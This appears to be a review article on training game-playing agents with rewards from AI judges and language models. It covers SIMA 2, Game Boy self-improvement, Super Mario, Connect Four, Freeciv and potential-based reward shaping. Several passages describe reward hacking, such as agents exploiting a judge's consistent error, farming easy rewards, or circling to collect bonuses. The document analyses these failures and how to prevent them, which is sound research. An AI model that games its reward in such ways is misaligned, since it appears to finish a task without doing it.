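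The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds because the scores came from the same Gemini judge that had supplied the reward, and the agent had practised the same tasks on which the team measured it. The agent had also trained to satisfy a rubric that deducts points for unnecessary actions. A person who stops to look around on the way to the berries may lose points, even if they still put the berries in the basket.

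To compare SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 in ASKA, the team had written programs that detect success from text and other signs on the screen. These programs would have been a better check, but the team does not report how the agent did on them after self-improvement. The team does show the improved agent finding a rain collector and putting out a campfire, two tasks it had to learn, but these are selected examples.

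### Gemini chooses the tasks

The second experiment used the whole loop. The researchers prompted the task setter to focus on skills that help a player advance in ASKA, such as gathering resources, crafting and building. SIMA 2 struggled at first with the crafting menu, which looks quite different from the menus in its training games. The task setter gave it more practice with the menu, and it eventually learned to use it.

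To test the result, the team started new games in which people instructed each agent through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of items that a player must make before the first villager can arrive. The self-improved agent got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

This is the best evidence that the loop works, because whether an agent has built a shelter in the game doesn't depend on how Gemini would score the video. The test is still small. People decided what the agent should do next, so it measures separate skills rather than the ability to plan its own way through a game. The team doesn't say how many games each agent played, or whether all three received the same instructions. An instructor who rephrases a failed request could get an agent further than one who moves on.

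The experiment also does not show how much of the progress came from Gemini's scores for each attempt, because the agent was also gaining experience of ASKA and being given a selection of useful tasks. Training another copy on the same attempts with the scores shuffled would show what the scores added. Klissarov and colleagues ran a similar control in NetHack when they gave an agent the same reward for every message.

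Google DeepMind's November announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes this as learning "without additional human-generated data". That is accurate in that the agent saw no human demonstrations of ASKA. But the agent was first trained on a large collection of human play, people's preferences shaped the scoring, and the researchers told the task setter which skills to favour.

### Practice in generated worlds

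Genie 3 is a world model from Google DeepMind that generates a scene from a text description or an image and updates it as the agent presses keys. The SIMA 2 researchers used it to create photorealistic scenes, then trained the agent in the urban ones and tested it in the natural ones. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a candy store or a red mushroom.

After practising in the urban scenes, SIMA 2 improved on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also outscored the original agent on most tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised, so it is unlikely to have merely memorised the urban scenes.

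However, the same Gemini judge scored both the training and the test. If it gives too high a score to an agent that walks directly towards something red, an agent that has learned to do so will score well in a forest too. A generated world has no list of objects that a program could check, so the natural alternative is to ask people. The team had five people rate each video in several of the commercial games, but it reports no human ratings for this experiment.

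### What SIMA 2 still does badly

The SIMA Team lists several limits. The agent has trouble with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checks on whether it has reached its goal. Its memory is short because it must process each new image quickly. It also has difficulty controlling the mouse and keyboard precisely and understanding complicated three-dimensional scenes. Google DeepMind released SIMA 2 only as a preview for a small group of academics and game developers.

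In 2026 Google DeepMind bought a minority stake in the studio behind the space game EVE Online, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio*. The company runs an offline copy of the game to study long-term planning, memory and continuous learning.

### A similar loop that made the agent worse

In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried self-improvement on ten Game Boy games from five series, including Pokémon and Zelda. An agent could practise only in the first game of each series. The test consisted of 500 short tasks, such as winning a battle. Software judged success by comparing the screen with stored images.

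One of their methods resembles the SIMA 2 loop. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, proposed tasks, attempted them and judged its own success. It then repeated the tasks it had judged complete, after a few random button presses to change the starting position. The researchers trained the agent to copy the repeats that Gemma judged successful.

The share of tasks completed fell from 40.7% to 22.6%, and in Pokémon Crystal from 36% to 4%. Ashok and colleagues suspect that Gemma often misjudged whether it had completed a task, so the agent learned to copy failures, but they did not measure how often this happened. The losses were larger in the games reserved for testing, which suggests that the agent also adapted too closely to the practice games. But this can't fully explain the decline, because the agent also got much worse at Pokémon Red, where it had practised.

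SIMA 2 had several advantages over this agent. It began with a great deal of human play, and a separate Gemini model judged it using a prompt the team had checked against human choices. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which a self-improving agent needs. But the two studies do show why a test that bypasses the judge is useful. Gemma's own verdicts determined which examples were used for training, and only the screen comparison revealed that the training had failed.

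### Odysseus: a reward from the game's memory

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseus*, also trained a vision-language model to play from the screen, but no model scored its play. Their game was Super Mario Land, in which Mario runs and jumps towards the right-hand end of each level. The reward at each turn is the distance he has moved forward:

$$r_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is Mario's horizontal position, which the training software reads from the game's memory, while the agent sees only the picture. As with MineCLIP's reward for changes in probability, gains and losses cancel out, so moving back and forth earns almost no reward.

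AI feedback came earlier, before RL began. The researchers took about 5,000 images from two videos of people completing the game. OpenAI's o3 described each image, reasoned about what Mario should do and chose the buttons to press. The student, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, learned to produce the same answers. This was mainly to teach it to recognise what was on the screen, since the original model sometimes confused Mario with his enemies.

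The table shows the average distance Mario covered in the five levels used for RL.

| Model | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, before training | 270 |
| After copying o3's answers | 262 |
| After RL only | 1,355 |
| After copying o3's answers, then RL | 1,512 |
| GPT-5.4, without training on the game | 310 |
| GLM-4.6V, without training on the game | 513 |
| Full length of a level | 2,316 |

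Copying o3 did not by itself improve the player, and Shi and colleagues note that o3 did not always choose good actions. But copying o3 made the later RL more effective, adding 157 units to the final distance. The other 1,085 units of the gain, about seven eighths of the total, came from RL on the game's own measure of progress.

The trained model also got further than the original outside its five training levels, by 41.5% on average from positions in five levels it had not practised, and by 23.1% in Super Mario Bros., a different game with a similar design. These gains are much smaller than the fivefold improvement in the training levels.

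GRPO, the RL algorithm that NVIDIA used for Alpamayo-R1, hardly worked in this game. An attempt can last more than 100 turns, and the agent has to learn which of its actions helped. Shi and colleagues had more success with PPO, an older algorithm, and a small extra network that estimates at each turn how much reward is still to come.

The researchers in this study used distance as both the reward and the test, so the agent trained on exactly what they measured. The measurement comes from the game, though, so the agent can't earn a reward by only appearing to have reached position 1,500. Few goals are this easy to measure. ASKA has no equivalent of Mario's horizontal position for a task such as building a shelter, and the researchers would need access to the game's memory even to count the logs in the player's hands.

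### Rewards and opponents written as code

Researchers can also avoid using a judge by building their own practice games, since they can then read any fact they want from the program. In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 16 simple games that involve skills such as aiming, fighting, steering and finding a way around obstacles. Ordinary code awards the points. The games vary their colours, layouts, camera angles and mouse sensitivity so that the agent does not depend on any one version.

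The agent first learned from 6,044 recordings of play, to which a VLM had added instructions and reasoning. At that stage, the 9-billion-parameter version completed 10.5% of 300 Minecraft tasks. After RL in the 16 practice games, which do not include Minecraft, it completed 38.3%. A larger version improved from 23.4% to about 41%. The best outside model in the comparison completed 12.6%. Ouyang and colleagues did not test SIMA 2, and SIMA 2's Minecraft results cover a different set of 50 tasks, so the two agents' results are not comparable.

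*Player-1* still required people to design the games. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), a coding agent takes a short description of a skill, such as avoiding moving obstacles, and writes the game, the tasks and the code that checks whether a player has completed them. It also writes a scripted player that reads exact positions from the game, like the privileged teachers in driving, and a student learns from that player's demonstrations. Each game has to pass five checks, and the agent gets up to three rounds to repair a game that fails. An error in the code that checks the tasks could still reward the wrong behaviour, but a person can find it by reading the code.

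Some of the newest agents have no game training. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four general-purpose agents that were given the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents wrote 2,783 short programs to control their characters and won on the Easy setting after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths. The game server's log records the win. The task was far longer than any SIMA 2 completed, but the agents used Mineflayer instead of playing from the screen. This library supplies positions, health and surrounding blocks as data and finds paths for the character, so the same approach would not work in a game that offers only a picture and a keyboard.

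## What wrong feedback does to game-playing agents, 2024 to 2026

Training on Gemma's verdicts made the Game Boy agent worse, but a judge can make many mistakes and still train a good agent. In one small grid game, an agent learned to play almost perfectly from comparisons that were right only 60% of the time. The damage depends largely on whether the errors are random or consistent.

### Random errors and consistent errors

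Suppose an agent can open a door or walk into a wall, and the judge should give a reward of 1 for the door and 0 for the wall. If the judge gives the opposite reward at random 20% of the time, the average reward is 0.8 for the door and 0.2 for the wall, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6. With 40% errors it shrinks to 0.2, and with 50% it disappears. As the difference shrinks, the agent needs more attempts to tell the actions apart. If the difference has to reach two standard errors, the agent needs about 4 attempts at each action with 20% errors and 48 with 40%.

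Suppose a judge watches an agent build shelters, and the judge's only mistake is that it always counts standing in an old ruin as finishing a shelter. At first the agent wanders into a ruin in 1% of attempts, so the judge is right 99% of the time. But going to the ruin earns a reward of 1, while trying to build a shelter earns 0.3 on average because the agent succeeds 30% of the time, so RL trains the agent to go to the ruin. Once it goes there every time, the judge is always wrong. Asking the judge twice would not help, because it would give the same answer. The agreement rates between driving judges and people come from fixed sets of drives, so they also don't show how accurate a judge would remain once an agent trained on its feedback.

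An agent can exploit only the errors it comes across, which may be why Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget.

Rewarding a failure usually does more harm than overlooking a success, partly because successes are rare early in training. If an agent succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts, a judge that misses 10% of successes still rewards 9 of them, but one that rewards 10% of failures gives 99 false rewards alongside the 10 true ones. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) flipped rewards at set rates and found that performance fell sharply as false rewards increased, while agents tolerated missed rewards much better.

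Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found the same pattern in games and traced many false rewards to similarity scores. Their reward models gave high scores to recordings played backwards and to instructions with "do not" added. A similarity score can also reward half a task, such as picking up a tool without repairing the machine. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for easy actions, such as moving in a certain direction, and neglected those that needed careful timing. Huang, Liu and colleagues also report that ELLM did well in a simplified version of Crafter, but in the original game did no better than agents rewarded only for exploring.

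### When a language model contradicts itself

If a language model gives different answers to the same question, at least some of them are wrong. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, designed a reward that shrinks when this happens:

1. The language model reads descriptions of two consecutive moments in a game and decides whether the second is an improvement. The researchers can ask about each pair several times.
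2. A small network learns a score σ for every moment from these answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. The agent's reward is the change in score from one moment to the next:

$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$$

Repeated answers work like the soft labels that Lee and colleagues used. For a single pair, if nine out of ten answers favour the second moment, its score ends up 2.2 higher than the first moment's. If the answers are evenly split, the scores end up equal and the agent gets no reward for the move, so a question that the model can't answer doesn't mislead the agent.

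If the score itself were the reward, the agent could earn it at every step by staying where it was, like the MineCLIP agents that stared at a portal.

The main tests were small grid games in which the agent had to reach a target. In the harder versions, it first had to fetch keys for one or two locked doors. The table shows the share of 1,000 pairs that each language model ranked correctly, followed by the accuracy of the scoring network trained on its answers.

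| Language model | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100%, 100% | 98%, 98% | 99%, 99% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 93%, 98% | 89%, 97% | 90%, 96% |
| Mixtral | 76%, 89% | 65%, 74% | 60%, 66% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 69%, 77% | 54%, 55% | 58%, 66% |

The scoring network was usually more accurate than the answers it learned from, presumably because fitting many similar moments at once cancelled out some of the errors.

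When GPT-4 or the larger Llama gave the answers, agents rewarded for changes in score learned fastest and reached the highest returns. No agent learned to get through a locked door reliably when Mixtral or the smaller Llama gave only one answer per pair.

Lin and colleagues then created artificial answers for the game with two locked doors by flipping correct rankings at random. At 60% accuracy, the agent's return was about 0 with one answer per pair and close to the maximum with ten. If each of ten independent answers is right 60% of the time, the majority is right for 63% of pairs and wrong for 17%, and 20% are ties, which add no reward.

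Asking a language model the same question again helps most when its errors are independent. If it gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, the score difference is 2.2 in the wrong direction. Some of Mixtral's errors were evidently inconsistent, because asking it about each pair five times improved training in all four tasks tested. But in a simulated hopping task, the prompt asked the models to compare the robot's speed, and the two weaker models encouraged it to go faster instead of simply moving forward. In that task, using their scores directly worked better than using changes in those scores.

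The group's 2025 paper *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* extends the method to teams. The language model judges each player separately, because one player's good move and another's bad move can cancel out in a joint verdict. Lin's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (2025), reports on both projects. In a game where two players have to operate two switches, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 needed two answers per pair to train a team to the best return.

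A consistent error can also have only a mild effect. In a rescue game, a ranking rule written by people always sent one player to clear the rubble blocking a passage, even if the player passed other rubble that it would have to come back for. Agents trained on this rule learned slightly more slowly than those trained on GPT-4o's rankings, but they still reached the best return.

### A bonus that the agent cannot farm

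Rewarding changes in a score is an old idea. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonuses a designer can add to a task's reward without changing the best policy. Their answer is potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and a move from *s* to *s′* earns the bonus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

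The discount γ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. Over an episode of *T* steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in the middle of the sum appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels out. If the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), whatever the agent did. The same holds from any later state, so the bonus lowers the value of every action in state *s* by the same Φ(*s*) and doesn't change which action is best.

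For example, an agent might have to go through two rooms, A and then B, to reach an exit beyond B. It loses 1 point for every move. To encourage progress, a designer adds 3 points for each move from A to B. Walking from A to B and back now earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, so without discounting, an agent that paces between the rooms can eventually collect more than any reward for leaving.

With potentials of 0 for A and 3 for B, the move to B adds 3 and the move back subtracts 3, so a lap loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus. The two also cancel with a discount factor of 0.9. The move to B adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the move back subtracts 3, which is discounted to 2.7 because it comes one step later.

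Klassen (2016) describes a case from 1998 in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise riding away, and the cyclist rode in circles around its starting point.

The guarantee doesn't cover learning speed. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that adding a potential has the same effect on learning as using its values as the agent's initial estimates of future reward. A poor potential therefore acts like poor initial estimates. If a judge gave room B a potential of −50, the agent would lose 50 points on entering and would have to discover that it gets them back on leaving. Even sensible potentials may save little time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in speed for a humanoid robot, though learning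 was much less sensitive to the scale of these bonuses than to that of ordinary ones.

Shaping also preserves any fault in the task's own reward, so the hallucinated Oracle in NetHack would still have counted as a success. Shaping needs a task reward to preserve, but Lin and colleagues used changes in score instead of the game's reward. Nothing corrected a wrong score, and they still needed a penalty for each step to prevent reward hacking.

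Finally, the potentials must stay fixed for the bonuses to cancel. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a potential that depends on a subgoal chosen by a language model. Its algorithm uses the same subgoal for both halves of each bonus, so the bonuses cancel while the subgoal stays the same but leave a remainder whenever it changes.

### LocusRL: the reward or the player?

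A language model can supply an agent's reward, choose its moves, or do both. Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *LocusRL*, tried to separate the effects of these two roles in Connect Four, where two players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. They trained four kinds of agent. The reward came from GLM-5.3-Flash, a language model that had scored 9,954 pairs of position and move in advance. The language model that chose moves was Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters.

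| Agent | Player | GLM's reward | Wins in 180 games, first three runs | Wins in 200 games, all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Small network | No | 93 | 133 |
| Reward | Small network | Yes | 96 | 133 |
| Policy | Qwen | No | 75 | 131 |
| Hybrid | Qwen | Yes | 65 | 125 |

In the first three runs, GLM's reward seemed to harm Qwen, but the whole deficit came from one run. In seven more runs, the reward's effect ranged from 17 percentage points worse to 17 points better and averaged almost zero. When Luan and colleagues tested the agents from all ten runs under the same conditions, GLM's reward made no difference to the small network, and Qwen won slightly less often with it. The comparison between the two players is less informative because they also differed in their training data and learning method.

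The researchers then examined what had happened to the reward on its way to the agent:

- **Accuracy.** GLM's scores pointed in the right direction for 80% of the combinations. It gave positive scores to 16% of avoidable mistakes.
- **Delivery.** GLM had scored only a fixed set of moves, so the small network received a score for 34% of its moves in training and Qwen for 43%.
- **Learning.** Qwen was not learning from its own play. It copied the moves of a simple program, and the logs indicate that a bad result only made it copy less strongly. The reward could not teach it to avoid a move.
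- **Execution.** In one game, the Hybrid agent repeatedly proposed a column that was already full. The software then chose another column for it and missed an immediate win.

After the researchers corrected the learning method, Qwen won 39 of 60 games without GLM's reward and 33 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A separate experiment on the small network tested the effect of consistent errors. The feedback came from hand-written rules instead of GLM, and the researchers reversed the sign of this reward for some agents while leaving the reward for winning unchanged. Agents trained only on the result won 57.2% of games, compared with 46.7% for those that also received the original rule-based reward and 2.8% for those that received the reversed one. The reversed reward did severe harm in all three training runs but none in an earlier test with only five updates, so a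 short trial may not reveal a bad reward.

The reason the original rules failed to help is less clear. Luan and colleagues later found errors in them, but the form of the reward may also have contributed. The rules gave a bonus of 0.6 points for creating a threat, and this bonus was not potential-based. At full weight, two threats would earn more than the 1 point for winning.

Luan and colleagues also tried two card games with hidden information. They would train on a language model's judgements only if at least 75% were correct. The first versions scored 38% in a simplified poker game and 24% in Goofspiel, a bidding game, and a revised Goofspiel version reached 62%. A revised poker version got 20 of 24 right, but they did not count this as a pass because they had already used all 24 situations during development. In Goofspiel, the better bid can depend on how the opponent plays, so some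 questions have no single right answer.

### Freeciv: judging a position by replaying it

Simple rules can check a Connect Four move, but the value of a decision in an empire-building game may become clear only many turns later. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Freeciv, an open-source game in which players found cities, research technologies and fight wars. Their agent played 120-turn games against three built-in computer players.

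Freeciv displays a running score that could serve as a reward, but it can mislead. Sending out settlers, for instance, lowers the score at first because the city loses citizens, but the new city may raise it later. Liu and colleagues call a pair of positions a "scoreboard trap" if the one with the higher score now leads to the lower score at the end. Traps made up 26% of the pairs in Freeciv, 8% in backgammon and 68% in Othello.

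Language models also usually chose the worse position in traps. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, identified the better position in 77% to 82% of ordinary pairs but only 26% to 34% of traps. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the errors on traps were systematic. Adding a warning to the prompt that scores can be misleading raised the five strongest models' accuracy on traps to only 32% to 38%.

The researchers therefore took their labels from the game. They saved a position, had Freeciv's built-in players finish the game from there, usually eight times, and averaged the final scores. They also used final scores from the agent's own games. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 10,800 pairs with clearly different results. It chose correctly in 77.5% of traps and 88% of ordinary pairs. Under a different set of game rules, its accuracy on traps fell to 59%.

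In a controlled comparison, two judges learned from the same 3,592 pairs, but with labels from different sources. The judge trained on labels from replays got 61% of traps right. The one trained on GPT-5.6's preferences got 39% right and had largely learned GPT-5.6's mistake.

To turn comparisons into a reward, the judge compares the current position with four reference positions whose final scores are known. If those scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the judge gives the current position an average 50% chance of being better, its potential is 25. Each decision then receives credit according to

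$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\lambda^{k-t}\big[\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big] + \lambda^{T-t}\big[R-\Phi(s_T)\big]$$

where *R* is the final score and λ is 0.9. Suppose the potential goes from 20 to 26 to 24 and the final score is 30. The first decision gets 6 − 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 6 = 9.06.

With λ = 1, the potentials would telescope and the credit would be *R* − Φ(*s*ₜ), or 10. A smaller λ ties credit more closely to what happened soon after the decision, but the potentials no longer cancel exactly. If the judge overrates a position by 10 points and the error becomes apparent 20 decisions later, the agent loses only 0.9²⁰ × 10 = 1.2 points, so the move into that position keeps 8.8 points of undeserved credit.

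Liu and colleagues trained the agent, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, first on the last 20 turns of the game, then on the last 40, the last 80 and finally all 120. Each gain in the table is the improvement in final score during one of these phases, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Gain, last 80 turns | Gain, full game | Final score, full game | Games in which the agent was eliminated |
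|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.21 | 4.2% |
| Running score | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.29 | 3.5% |
| Judge | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.30 | 9.7% |
| Running score early, judge later | – | 5.21 | 22.37 | 6.0% |
| Final score early, judge later | – | 5.15 | 23.35 | 4.0% |

The judge helped most in the phase with 80 turns left, where the paper emphasises its 77% larger gain, but it was not the best reward in any other phase. The gains are also measured from different starting levels, because each agent continued from its own earlier training and the agents given the two mixed rewards continued from the judge-trained agent. By the end, the agent trained on the best mixed reward led the one trained on the running score by only 0.06 points, and the agent trained on the judge alone did worst. Qwen3 scored 7.38 before training, so RL on the game's own scores could account for almost all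 of the improvement.

The judge recognised traps better than the running score did, but traps were a minority of the comparisons in the agent's own games. Across all positions in the full-length games analysed, the running score predicted the final ranking better than the judge at every stage. The difference was largest in the first 30 turns, when the judge's ranking was almost unrelated to the result.
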